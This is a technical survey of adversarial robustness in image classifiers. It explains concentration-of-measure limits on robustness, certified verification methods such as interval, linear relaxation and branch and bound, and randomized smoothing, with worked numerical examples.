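The network's decision boundary is an ellipsoid. The network makes no errors if every coefficient αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.592 and 1. A larger coefficient causes errors on the inner sphere, and a smaller one causes errors on the outer sphere. Checking the coefficients therefore shows whether errors exist, without sampling or attacks.

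After training on 50 million points, all 500 coefficients were in the correct range, so the network was perfect. After training on one million points, the network again made no errors on 20 million random test points, but 325 of its coefficients were wrong. Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at 10⁻²⁰ from a normal approximation. (The caption to their histogram gives 394 wrong coefficients and a rate of 10⁻¹¹. Either rate is far too low to detect by counting.)

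The errors are rare because the score of a random input averages over the coefficients. Suppose half of the coefficients are 1.2 and the other half are 0.4, so that every coefficient is wrong. A typical point on the inner sphere has half of its squared length in each group of coordinates, so its score is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 and it is classified correctly. An error requires three quarters of the squared length to be in the first group, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷. But an attacker can turn a typical point into an error by rotating it 15 degrees, which moves it a distance of 0.26. If the errors instead formed a spherical cap of the same size, a typical point would be about 0.38 away from it.

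Further training can introduce errors into a perfect network. Gilmer and colleagues started one quadratic network with all its coefficients in the correct range and continued training it. The average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps the attack found errors again, because training minimizes the average loss even if this moves some coefficients out of the correct range.

The theorem limits the distance to an error. For correctly labelled inputs on the inner sphere, this distance is only an upper bound on Δ(x). A perfect classifier with its boundary at radius 1.15 has Δ(x) = 0.15 on the inner sphere, because an attacker can move straight outwards, off the sphere. At error rates below about 0.04%, the theorem's limit is above 0.15, so it adds nothing to what the spacing of the two classes already implies.

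### Data from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, extended the argument from spheres to images. They assume that a smooth generator g produces each image from a latent vector of independent standard normal numbers. In the simplest version of the smoothness condition, moving the latent vector by a distance t changes the image by at most Lt, for some constant L.

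Let aᵢ be the number for which Φ(aᵢ) is the probability that an image gets any label other than i. Theorem 1 then states that the share of images within distance η of another generated image with a different label is at least

Σᵢ [Φ(aᵢ + η/L) − Φ(aᵢ)].

The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, in which a half-space (everything on one side of a plane) replaces the cap. For each label, the latent vectors with any other label form a set, and widening that set by η/L adds at least as much probability as widening a half-space of equal probability by the same amount. If no label covers more than half of the images, the share is at least 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)).

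At η = 2L, the simplified formula guarantees 83%, and the sum gives 95% for two equally common labels. Suppose that L is 1 and that the images are scaled to match the latent vector's typical length. With 100 latent numbers, that length is about 10, so 2L is about 20% of it. With 10,000 latent numbers, 2L would be about 2%.

Unlike the sphere theorem, this one also covers perfect classifiers, because it concerns changed labels instead of errors. The same reasoning applies to the labels people give. Fawzi and colleagues therefore conclude that if people are robust to small changes, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with very many latent dimensions.

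They compared the limit with several networks on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and on CIFAR-10. They used a trained generator with 100 latent numbers in place of the real distribution. They divided every distance by the typical length of an image or latent vector and reported the 25th percentile. On SVHN, the limit was 0.36, and the measured boundary distance of their best network, ResNet-101, was 0.014. On CIFAR-10, the limit was 0.10, and the measured distance was 0.0002 for a standard Wide ResNet and 0.002 for one with adversarial training.

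Their measurements in the latent space and among generated images make it possible to split each gap into three factors.

| Source of the gap | House numbers, ResNet-101 | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent distance below its limit | 2.4 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Estimate of the generator's smoothness | 4.8 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Shorter perturbations outside the generator's range | 2.2 | 30 | 4.2 |
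| Total | 26 | 500 | 50 |

Only a small part of the first factor comes from slack in the bound. No classifier reaches the limit exactly, because ten labels cannot all occupy half-spaces, but one that picks the largest of ten latent numbers gets within about 25% of it. The rest of the first factor comes from how the networks divide up the latent space. The second factor comes from slack in the proof, because the smoothness condition allows the image to change faster than an attacker can usually make it change.

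The third factor appears because an attacker can also use images that the generator would never produce. Fawzi and colleagues prove that a modified classifier can keep this factor to at most 2 by replacing each input with the nearest generated image and then labeling that image. The factor of 30 for the standard CIFAR-10 network is therefore mostly a weakness of the network. All three totals may be too low, since the attack can overestimate distances.

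The theorem also assumes that the generator matches the distribution of real images. If the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions (the least average movement that turns one into the other) is δ, the limit on the average boundary distance rises by δ. For photographs, δ could be larger than the original limit. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) extends the approach to generators that are not smooth across classes.

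### How spread out are real images?

Unlike points on a sphere, image data vary much more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set for handwritten digits by placing a plane perpendicular to the direction of greatest variation so that it cut off 1% of the images. The average distance from an image to this set was 6.59. The average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3 for a standard convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, and 5.0 for an adversarially trained network with an error rate of 1.4%. An upper bound on average distance that holds for every error set of 1% cannot be below 6.59 for these images, so it cannot explain the standard network's 1.3.

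*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) generalized this idea into a method for estimating from samples how far errors of a given total size can be from the data. In most of its tests on digits and CIFAR-10, the best robust networks fell far below the estimated limit on robustness.

*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓ_p-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) found a wider gap on CIFAR-10 by using half-spaces as candidate error sets, with each colour value allowed to change by up to 8/255. The best error set from the earlier method put 18.1% of the images within that distance of an error. At the same permitted error rate, the new search found a set that put only 6.3% within that distance. This is close to the permitted error rate, so concentration of measure explains almost none of the vulnerability of existing networks on CIFAR-10.

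The classifier behind the 6.3% figure is hypothetical. It gives the true label everywhere outside the chosen error set, and there may be no training method that could find it. The search also ignores which inputs are hard to label. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that a realistic limit has to take the labels into account.

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) asked what the data must look like if a robust classifier exists. They scale the inputs to fit inside a ball of radius 1. An input is safe from perturbations of length ε only if its whole ε-ball has the same label, so the safe inputs of a class occupy the class's region after it has shrunk by ε on all sides. In d dimensions, this shrinking leaves at most a fraction (1 − ε)^d of the region's volume, which is less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰ for d = 3,072 and ε = 0.1.

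If a classifier is robust on most of its inputs, the data of at least one class must fit into an exponentially small volume. Pal and colleagues call such data concentrated, but "localised" avoids confusion with concentration of measure. Localised data are necessary for robustness but not sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same small volume. If the small sets are also far enough apart, giving each class's label to every point within ε of its set produces a robust classifier.

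Their example on the sphere shows how the limits can fail to constrain robustness when data are localised. The distance of a class 1 input from a pole, measured along the sphere, is uniform between 0 and 0.1. Class 2 is uniform over the rest of the sphere, and a flat boundary at distance 0.1 from the pole separates the classes. In high dimension, perturbations of length 0.01 can change the label of only the outer tenth of class 1 and almost none of class 2, together about 5% of all inputs. A general limit for the sphere depends on the highest density of the data, which is infinite at the pole, so the limit gives no information here.

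The earlier theorems assume data without such peaks, so the results of Pal and colleagues do not contradict them. Those results also do not provide a general way to find the robust classifier.

### The effect of image resolution

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested whether image classes are localised and, separately, whether larger images are easier to attack. They used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and images from ten AI generators.

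To measure localisation, they fitted a box around each class's images, aligned with the directions in which the class varies, and wrote its volume as exp(−λd). For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. They then put λ into a bound by Shafahi and colleagues for inputs with colour values between 0 and 1. The bound guarantees attacks only if the mean squared change per colour value exceeds λ/π. For λ = 0.80, that means changing a typical value by half its range. Successful attacks needed a mean squared change of only about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶.

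The box estimate is rough. To have enough images, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues generated at least 30,000 per class by rotating, cropping and otherwise altering at least a few hundred originals. At 96 × 96 pixels, d is 27,648, so there are barely more images than dimensions and the box is probably too small. This may account for some of the rise in λ. But λ would have to be about 2,000 times smaller than any of their estimates before the limit gave any information about changes of 10⁻⁴.

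They then trained 192 networks at four resolutions, with several designs and defences. The table shows the perturbation length that was enough to fool the most robust network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. These lengths are calculated from the published mean squared changes.

| Images | Mean squared change, 64 × 64 | Mean squared change, 400 × 400 | Length, 64 × 64 | Length, 400 × 400 |
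|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The change per colour value falls by a factor of 6 to 23, which supports the claim that attacks become less visible at higher resolution. However, the Euclidean distance to the boundary grows by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7, while the length of the images grows by a factor of about 6.

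Geometry does not even force the required change per colour value to fall as images get larger. A classifier for 128 × 128 images could average each 2 × 2 block of pixels and pass the result to the 64 × 64 network. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so an attacker would need at least as large a change per colour value as when attacking the 64 × 64 network directly. The networks trained on larger images evidently use the extra pixels in a way that makes them easier to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether high-dimensional geometry, the data or the network design is responsible.

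### Random convolutional networks

Isoperimetry can also apply to the network's weights, and then the data do not have to be spread out. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) considers convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at many positions of the input. The input x has d channels, meaning d numbers at each position. The first layer's weights are random, and their distribution stays the same under any rotation of the channels.

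For a fixed input, choosing such a network at random is equivalent to fixing the network and rotating the input at random. If the activations are odd functions (σ(−t) = −σ(t)), half of the rotated inputs have a positive score and half a negative one. An isoperimetric inequality for rotations then implies that nearly every rotated input is close to inputs of both signs. With probability at least 1 − 2exp(−τ²/32), a perturbation no longer than τ‖x‖/√(d − 2) changes the sign of the score, unless the score is zero. The guarantee is stronger for inputs whose values vary a lot between positions.

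A probability of 95% requires τ = 10.9. A fully connected first layer has a single position, so for a CIFAR-10 photograph d is 3,072 and the limit is 20% of the image's length. If the first layer cuts the image into separate 16 × 16 colour patches, d is 768 and the limit is at most 39%. The theorem does not cover an ordinary convolution over a colour image, which has only three channels, because it requires an even d. The formula would be useless with so few channels anyway. With odd activations, replacing x by −x always changes the sign, and that perturbation has length 2‖x‖.

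Daniely also proves a version for ReLU networks of fixed depth, but its constants are not explicit, so it gives no numerical bound for a particular network.

"Random" here excludes trained networks, because training adjusts the first layer to the data and its weights then favour some directions over others. Networks in which only the later layers are trained are also excluded, because the theorem requires those layers to be independent of the first. The result therefore describes untrained networks, whose labels are no better than guesses. It shows that small perturbations can change a network's labels even without training, but the proof gives no method for finding them.

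### When the limits are close to the truth

These limits are accurate when the input distribution is known and the classifier's boundary is nearly as simple as a plane. Both conditions roughly held for the 60 networks on the concentric spheres. For photographs, the distribution is unknown, and the available estimates suggest it is too localised for the limits to explain much.

Even when the distribution is known, a bound that holds for every classifier can be far from the actual robustness of one with a complicated boundary. Fawzi and colleagues describe a classifier that divides the latent space into a checkerboard of cubes of side length 1, with two alternating labels. With 100 latent dimensions, more than 99% of latent vectors are within 0.05 of a different label, but the general theorem guarantees this for only 4% of them.

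A limit can still reveal a faulty attack. If an attack finds errors at an average distance of 0.3 for a classifier with a 1% error rate on a sphere with d = 500, it has missed nearer errors, because the average distance to the nearest error cannot exceed 0.104. The CIFAR-10 limit is too loose for this check because it is 50 to 500 times the measured distances. An attack that overestimated those distances tenfold would still pass.

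## Certified bounds for deep networks and where they lose tightness

The CIFAR-10 limit is loose partly because it has to hold for every classifier. A certificate applies to one network at one input, so it can use the network's weights. In *SoK*, a survey of certification methods, Li, Xie and Li (2020) describe certification as minimising the margin (the predicted label's score minus another label's) over all perturbations of length up to r. If the minimum is positive for every other label, r is a certified radius.

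A complete verifier determines whether the minimum is positive. An incomplete one computes a lower bound on the minimum, so it can fail to certify a robust input. The table lists four kinds of certificate, generally from loosest to tightest, with their computational complexity from the survey for a network of l layers with w units each.

| Certificate | What it computes | Cost grows like |
|---|---|---|
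| Lipschitz | The most that each layer can stretch a perturbation | lw² |
| Interval | A lowest and highest value for every unit | lw² |
| Linear relaxation | Linear functions of the input that lie below and above every unit | lw³ |
| Branch and bound | The same bounds, separately for many cases | up to 2^(lw) |

### Four certificates for one small network

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to check by hand:

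- h₁ = ReLU(3x₁ + x₂ + 1)
- h₂ = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ + 1)
- f = 2 + h₁ − h₂

ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The sign of f decides the label. At the origin, f is 2 and both units are on (their inputs are positive). While both stay on, f equals 2 + 2x₂, which reaches zero at x₂ = −1. To the left of the point (0, −1), h₁ switches off and the boundary bends away from the origin. The nearest boundary point is therefore (0, −1), and Δ = 1.

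The Lipschitz constant of a layer is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. For a weight matrix, this is the largest singular value, and a ReLU does not increase distances. Here the constants are 3√2 for the first layer and √2 for the second, with product 6. A perturbation of length r can therefore lower the score by at most 6r, so the certified radius is 2/6 = 0.33.

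Most of this slack comes from multiplying the two constants. The first layer stretches most along x₁, but this changes h₁ and h₂ equally, and the second layer cancels the change by subtracting one from the other. The steepest slope of f is √10 ≈ 3.16, which would certify 0.63. The rest arises because that slope occurs only where one unit is off, while the slope on the shortest path to the boundary is 2.

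Within distance r of the origin, the input of each hidden unit can vary between 1 − √10·r and 1 + √10·r. Interval bound propagation combines the smallest possible h₁ with the largest possible h₂, which gives f ≥ 2 − 2√10·r and a certified radius of 0.316. This bound is loose because the smallest h₁ requires a step to the left and the largest h₂ requires a step to the right, so no single perturbation produces both.

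**Linear relaxation.** This method keeps track of how each unit depends on the input, so it can cancel terms that the interval method cannot. It approximates only the ReLUs that might be either on or off. If the input z of such a unit lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

for any slope α from 0 to 1. Replacing h₁ by its lower line and h₂ by its upper line gives a linear function that is never above f. The minimum of a linear function over a ball is easy to calculate. With α = 1 the certified radius is 0.715, and with the best slope, about 0.78, it is 0.738. With α = 0 it falls back to 0.316, the interval result. The remaining slack is mostly due to h₂, whose upper line at that radius is almost 1 too high at z = 0.

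**Branch and bound.** Splitting the problem into two cases removes the slack:

- If the second unit is off, f = 2 + h₁, which is at least 2.
- If it is on, f = 2 + h₁ − (3x₁ − x₂ + 1). Since h₁ is never below 3x₁ + x₂ + 1, f is at least 2 + 2x₂, and therefore at least 2 − 2r.

The score stays positive in both cases for every r below 1, so the certificate is exact.

| Certificate | Certified radius (Δ = 1) |
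|---|---|
| Interval | 0.316 |
| Product of Lipschitz constants | 0.333 |
| Linear relaxation, α = 1 | 0.715 |
| Linear relaxation, best α | 0.738 |
| Branch and bound, one split | 1 |

Counting flips would also locate this boundary accurately (the noise radius for q = 1% is 1.002), but only because the network has two inputs.

### How slack builds up with depth

Suppose every layer turns a pair of values (a, b) into ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2), with biases large enough to keep all ReLUs active. Each layer preserves distances, and two consecutive layers restore the original pair up to an additive constant. But interval bounds widen by a factor of √2 at every layer because the method treats the two values as independent. After 20 layers, the intervals are 1,024 times too wide. The product of the Lipschitz constants is exactly 1, so the Lipschitz certificate has no slack.

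The Lipschitz certificate is loose on a different network, in which odd layers double a and halve b, and even layers do the reverse. The interval bounds are exact for this network. After 20 layers, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is 2²⁰, about a million, although the network as a whole does not stretch its input.

Linear relaxation has no slack in either network, since it multiplies the layers together before it computes a bound. It loses accuracy only at units that could be either on or off. At such a unit, the upper line is too high by up to −ul/(u − l), which doubles if the range of z doubles. The wider range then passes to the next layer, where more units could be either on or off. The certified radius can therefore shrink rapidly with depth even if the decision boundary stays where it is.

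### Training a network for certification

Certified training uses the certificate in the training loss. For example, it can penalise the network for the worst margin that interval propagation allows, instead of the margin on the clean image. This favours weights that do not rely on large terms cancelling. The score

f = 2 + 2·ReLU(x₂) − 2·ReLU(−x₂)

equals 2 + 2x₂ everywhere, so it agrees with the first network near the origin and also has Δ = 1. Within distance r, both ReLUs lie between 0 and r. Interval propagation gives f ≥ 2 − 2r, and the certified radius is 1. The two networks are equally robust at the origin, but the interval certificate for the first one is less than a third as large.

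Another approach is to design the layers so that the whole network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. If changing every pixel by up to ε can change each score by at most ε, then a margin above 2ε certifies the image. The certificate that takes the least computation is then competitive with the others. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), SortNet, a network of this type, has the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8/255 per colour value.

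Li and colleagues report that most incomplete methods cannot certify high robustness for adversarially trained networks, but complete verifiers can when the networks are small. At least for these small networks, the low certified figures come from slack in the incomplete methods' certificates rather than from fragility in the networks.

### Complete verification

With k units that might be on or off, there are up to 2^k cases. For k = 50 that is about 10¹⁵, and image networks can have thousands of such units. Branch and bound avoids checking most cases individually by computing a bound for a whole group and splitting the group only if the bound is too loose. A tighter bound therefore certifies a larger radius without splitting and also saves time. In the small example, one split was enough even though two units could change state.

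The tool α,β-CROWN came first in the 2026 verification competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) summarise in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The α refers to the slopes of the lower lines, which the tool improves by gradient ascent, and the β refers to its use of the conditions that each split creates.

The small network shows why these conditions matter. Suppose the first unit is off and the second is on. The score is then 1 − 3x₁ + x₂, and its minimum over the whole ball is negative once r exceeds 0.316. But that minimum lies outside this case, at a point where the first unit is on. Within the case, 3x₁ + x₂ + 1 is zero or negative, so adding it to the score gives a lower bound of 2 + 2x₂, which certifies the case up to r = 1. In general, the tool multiplies each condition by a number β ≥ 0 and searches for the values that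 give the highest lower bound.

A complete verifier gives an answer for every input only if it has unlimited time. The competition sets a time limit for each instance (one network with one property to prove) and allows at most six hours for a whole benchmark. With 100 images, the limit could be 3.6 minutes each. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns none and a wrong answer loses 150.

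Rounding errors can make even a complete verifier's answer ambiguous. Most verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, but the network runs in floating point. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints slightly, so one tool could prove a property, another could disprove it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 a counterexample has to satisfy the input constraints exactly. If it meets the output constraints only to within 10⁻⁴, it still earns full points but cannot overturn another tool's proof. A flip found by sampling may also be caused by rounding, and not exist in the exact network, if the top two scores are nearly tied.

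Deng, He and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of cases matters in *FocusBranch*. They consider attackers who can change any five pixels of an image by any amount. An image of a handwritten digit has about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five pixels, too many to check one at a time. Their method covers many sets with a single bound and splits a group only when its bound fails. If a fully split case still fails, an exact solver decides it. On fully connected networks, the method verified 87.2% of the candidate images, in 75 seconds on average, compared with 42.5% for the strongest earlier tool. On convolutional networks, it verified 85.9%, compared with 61.4% for the earlier tool. Both tools tested the same networks, so the earlier tool's lower figures are not evidence that the networks are less robust.

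### Certified accuracy and attacked accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and a verifier certifies at a given radius. Attacked accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after an attack within that radius. For one network and one radius,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy ≤ ordinary accuracy.

The gap between certified and attacked accuracy consists of images for which the verifier found no proof and the attack found no error. Given enough time, a complete verifier would decide each one. A gap between certified and attacked distances, like the one reported earlier, need not produce a gap in accuracy, since the two accuracies agree if the chosen radius is below every image's certified distance.

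*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* reports an ordinary accuracy of 55.13% and a certified accuracy of 35.52% for a CIFAR-10 network distilled from an adversarially trained one. These figures probably refer to changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, because networks do much better at 2/255, the smaller radius in common use. The verifier certifies about 64% of the images that the network classifies correctly. The true robust accuracy lies somewhere between the certified and ordinary accuracies, and an attack on the same network at the same radius would lower the upper limit.

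A certificate of this kind guarantees little in Euclidean terms. The perturbations it covers, up to 8/255 per colour value, fill a box. Some of them have a Euclidean length of 1.74, but the certificate proves only that Δ(x) is at least 0.031, the radius of the largest Euclidean ball inside the box.

An ℓ∞ certificate of radius 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 distance of at least 8/255 to the decision boundary, but it guarantees much more about random noise. On a sphere of radius 0.3 in 3,072 dimensions, almost ten times that distance from the input, a typical entry of the noise has size 0.0054, and the chance that any entry exceeds 8/255 in size is about 0.002%. The label can flip only if an entry exceeds 8/255, so the flip rate is at most about 0.002%. Sampling would need about 150,000 draws without a flip to support the same claim with 95% confidence.

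Networks in this field are small by current standards. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses the usual seven-layer convolutional network and simplifies its last convolutional layer to save computation on the larger images of TinyImageNet. Even at this size, complete verification can require considerable hardware. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses computers with four data-centre GPUs each to verify networks on every dataset except handwritten digits.

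### Certified bounds on the flip rate

The certificates so far rule out all label flips within a radius. A proof can instead bound how often random noise flips the label. PROVEN, the method of Weng and colleagues discussed earlier, does this with its linear lower bound on the margin. That linear function is negative wherever the label flips, so the probability that it is negative is an upper bound on the flip rate.

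In the small network, noise of length 1.2 flips the label 10% of the time, but the best upper bound from the linear relaxation above is 42%. No perturbation of length 0.9 can flip the label, but the bound at that length is still 28%.

In high dimension, a linear function of random noise is rarely far from its value at the centre, so PROVEN can certify a larger radius than a worst-case certificate. On a deep network the gain can be modest, and it was only about a third in Anderson and Sojoudi's comparison. One reason is that the linear function has to lie below the margin for every perturbation in the region, including those the noise almost never produces. Enlarging the region makes this linear bound looser everywhere.

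Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, avoid a single linear bound for the whole region. Applied to flips, their method works as follows:

1. Start with one box that contains all possible noisy inputs.
2. Compute lower and upper bounds on the margin in the box by linear relaxation.
3. If the bounds prove that the whole box keeps the label, add the box's probability to a "safe" total. If they prove that the whole box flips, add it to a "flipped" total.
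4. Otherwise, cut the box in two along one input and repeat steps 2 and 3 for each part.

At any time, the flip rate is at least the flipped total and at most 1 minus the safe total. Both bounds hold with certainty, apart from rounding errors, which the implementation does not control. They converge to the flip rate if the probability of a tie is zero.

Boetius and colleagues tested the method on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units. They bounded the share of inputs that violate a safety property. This share takes the place of the flip rate here. The table compares their bounds with the exact rates, which another program took 4.5 to 12.5 hours to compute. It also includes ε-ProVe, which gives an upper limit with 99.9% confidence in about a minute or less.

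| Network | Exact rate | ε-ProVe limit | Bounds after 1 hour | After 1 minute | After 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 1.43% | 3.61% | 1.12–1.75% | 0.61–2.26% | 0.17–2.92% |
| 4,9 | 0.15% | 0.73% | 0.08–0.29% | 0–1.55% | 0–3.31% |
| 5,8 | 2.20% | 4.52% | 1.97–2.57% | 1.55–3.10% | 0.90–4.13% |

For two of the three networks, the guaranteed upper bound after ten seconds is lower than the ε-ProVe limit. The new method gave a tighter bound in less time in 13 of the 36 cases compared.

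Plain sampling would be far more precise than either method here. With 100,000 random inputs, the estimate for network 4,3 would typically be within 0.12 percentage points of the true rate at 99.9% confidence, and this small network can process them in seconds. The ε-ProVe limit is more than two percentage points too high, which sampling error alone cannot explain. The branch-and-bound method is worth the extra computation when certainty matters or when violations may be too rare for sampling to count. If no violation exists, it can sometimes prove that the rate is exactly zero, which sampling cannot do.

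The computation required rises steeply with the number of inputs, d. The undecided boxes lie along the decision boundary, a surface of dimension d − 1. Halving their width roughly halves the undecided probability but multiplies the number of boxes by 2^(d−1), or 16 for five inputs. By this estimate, 60 times as much computing should narrow the gap between the bounds by a factor of 60^(1/4), about 2.8. Between one minute and one hour of computing, the gap narrowed by a factor of 2.6 for two of the networks and 7.4 for the third. For a 784-pixel image, halving the gap would take about 10²³⁶ times as much computing.

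On census data, the method solved problems with up to seven inputs within 30 minutes but took more than an hour with eight. Network size mattered much less. With four inputs, using a single layer of up to 10,000 units made little difference to the running time, though Boetius and colleagues caution that the larger networks were no more accurate on those data and may not have had more complex decision boundaries.

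Another test perturbed two of the five ACAS Xu inputs at 25 reference points and bounded the probability of each label. This took 21 seconds on average, compared with a reported 33 minutes for an earlier program.

The best worst-case verifiers split on whether a unit is on or off, which scales better than splitting the input space. This is difficult for probabilities because the resulting regions are not boxes, and calculating their probabilities takes a lot of computation. Splitting the input space into boxes requires noise for which the probability of a box has a simple formula. Uniform noise in a box and Gaussian noise both qualify, but uniform noise on a sphere does not.

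### Tube bounds for sigmoid networks

The tube bounds of Lezeau and Lotz cover all random inputs at once and need only the size of a network, its activation function and a smoothness condition. Let X be a random point, uniform in a ball around p or Gaussian with mean p. They define

C = ‖X − p‖ / (distance from X to the decision boundary),

and bound the probability that this ratio exceeds a number t. If p is an image, the numerator is the length of the perturbation. The denominator is the boundary distance of the perturbed image, not that of p, so the theorem bounds neither Δ(p) nor the flip rate.

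For a sigmoid network with one hidden layer of ten units, two inputs and two labels, the leading term of their general bound is

2⁴⁶ · 2 · 6¹⁰ / t ≈ 8.5 × 10²¹/t.

The bound is below 1 only if t is larger than about 8.5 × 10²¹. It therefore gives no information about a perturbed point unless the point's distance to the boundary is less than about 10⁻²² of the perturbation's length. Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so it usually could not resolve such a distance.

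The exact probability for one straight boundary through p is about 0.64/t. Ten steep sigmoid units can produce ten parallel lines, and if these all pass close to p, the probability is about 6.4/t. Other arrangements of ten units might give more, but the general bound exceeds this example by a factor of about 10²¹. Nearly all of the excess comes from Khovanskii's theorem, which limits the number of solutions to a system of equations with such functions. The theorem applies to a very wide class of functions and makes little use of the special form of a sigmoid layer. Depth makes the bound worse, and for two hidden layers of ten units the leading term is about 2 × 10⁷⁹/t.

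For a single hidden layer, Lezeau and Lotz prove a bound of order w^d/t, where w is the number of hidden units and d the number of inputs. It requires that:

- the activation is the logistic sigmoid, and the scores are weighted sums of the hidden units plus constants, optionally followed by softmax;
- the first-layer weights are fractions with a common denominator;
- wherever two scores tie, their difference has a nonzero gradient.

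The biases and output weights can be any real numbers. The proof replaces each input with an exponential, which turns the network's score into a ratio of polynomials. Along any straight line, the numerator becomes a sum of exponentials, and a sum of M different exponentials has at most M − 1 zeros. This limits how many times the line can cross the boundary, just as the degree does for a polynomial classifier.

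Let L be the largest whole number obtained by multiplying the first-layer weights by the common denominator. The results for ten units and two inputs with L = 1 are as follows.

| Statement | Probability that C exceeds t | Informative for t above |
|---|---|---|
| General bound | 8.5 × 10²¹/t | 8.5 × 10²¹ |
| Bound of order w^d | 5.3 × 10⁵/t | 5.3 × 10⁵ |
| Its more detailed form | about 1,760/t for very large t | about 8,100 |
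| Ten parallel lines near p | about 6.4/t | |

The detailed form is much tighter than the general bound, but it is still about 275 times the value for ten parallel lines. It allows a straight line to cross the boundary 440 times, whereas a line can cross the ten parallel lines at most ten times.

The new bound also depends on the precision of the weights. If the first-layer weights lie between −1 and 1 and have two decimal places, L can be 100, and the bound of order w^d rises from 5.3 × 10⁵/t to about 4 × 10¹³/t. Rounding the weights to fewer decimal places would lower the bound sharply, while often barely moving the boundary.

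The number of inputs matters even more, because it is the exponent. For ten units and a 784-pixel image, the leading term of the detailed form is above 10¹⁰³⁶/t, while that of the general bound is about 6 × 10⁴⁵/t. The newer result therefore improves on the general bound for wide networks with few inputs, but it is much worse for an image network with a narrow hidden layer, where both are useless in practice. Lezeau and Lotz conjecture that a similar polynomial dependence on width holds for deeper networks, at least for one of the geometric quantities behind the bound.

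## Certificates built from sampled noise: randomized smoothing

The deep-network certificates described above need the network's weights, and the tighter ones are impractical for the large networks used on ImageNet. Sampling needs only predicted labels, but it cannot prove a lower bound on the sampled network's boundary distance. Randomized smoothing avoids both problems by replacing the network, called the base classifier, with a smoothed classifier built from it. The smoothed classifier gives x the label that the base classifier gives most often to x plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate.

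### The theorem and its proof

Lecuyer and colleagues first proved a robustness guarantee for such classifiers, and Li and colleagues improved it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the best possible one. Suppose the base classifier gives label A to noisy copies of x with probability p, and p is above one half. Then the smoothed classifier gives label A to every input closer to x than

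R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. The radius is σ for p = 84%, 2.33σ for p = 99% and 3.09σ for p = 99.9%.

If the base classifier also gives x itself the label A, then 1 − p is its flip rate q under Gaussian noise, and R equals z_q · σ, as in the flat formula. The theorem needs no assumption about the base classifier's boundary, but it bounds the distance from x to the smoothed classifier's boundary.

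The proof looks for the worst base classifier that is consistent with p:

1. Move x by a perturbation δ. The smoothed label stays the same if the base classifier still gives A to more than half of the noisy copies, which are now centred on x + δ.
2. Among all regions that have probability p under the noise around x, find the one with the lowest probability under the noise around x + δ.
3. The ratio of the two noise densities (new to old) depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it increases in that direction. The worst region therefore contains all the points on the low side of a plane perpendicular to δ. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from the theory of hypothesis tests.
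4. The plane is σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move it is closer by ‖δ‖, so the probability of A is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which is above one half whenever ‖δ‖ is less than R.

A base classifier with exactly this flat boundary could exist, so no larger radius follows from p alone.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that the same argument applies to the average of any function with values between 0 and 1. For example, if 1% of the noisy copies of x have a different label from x, then at most 9.2% of the noisy copies of an input at distance σ from x have a different label from x.

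### From votes to a radius

For a neural network, nobody can calculate p exactly. Cohen and colleagues therefore estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of x and note the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. Compute the one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower limit for p, with a failure probability of α = 0.001.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the label and the radius that the theorem gives for this limit. Otherwise abstain.

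The second sample has to be fresh because the most frequent label in the first may have led by chance. If the label chosen from the first sample is wrong, the second will usually show this, and the algorithm abstains. The failure probability applies to each input separately, so among 10,000 certified images about ten could have a radius that is too large.

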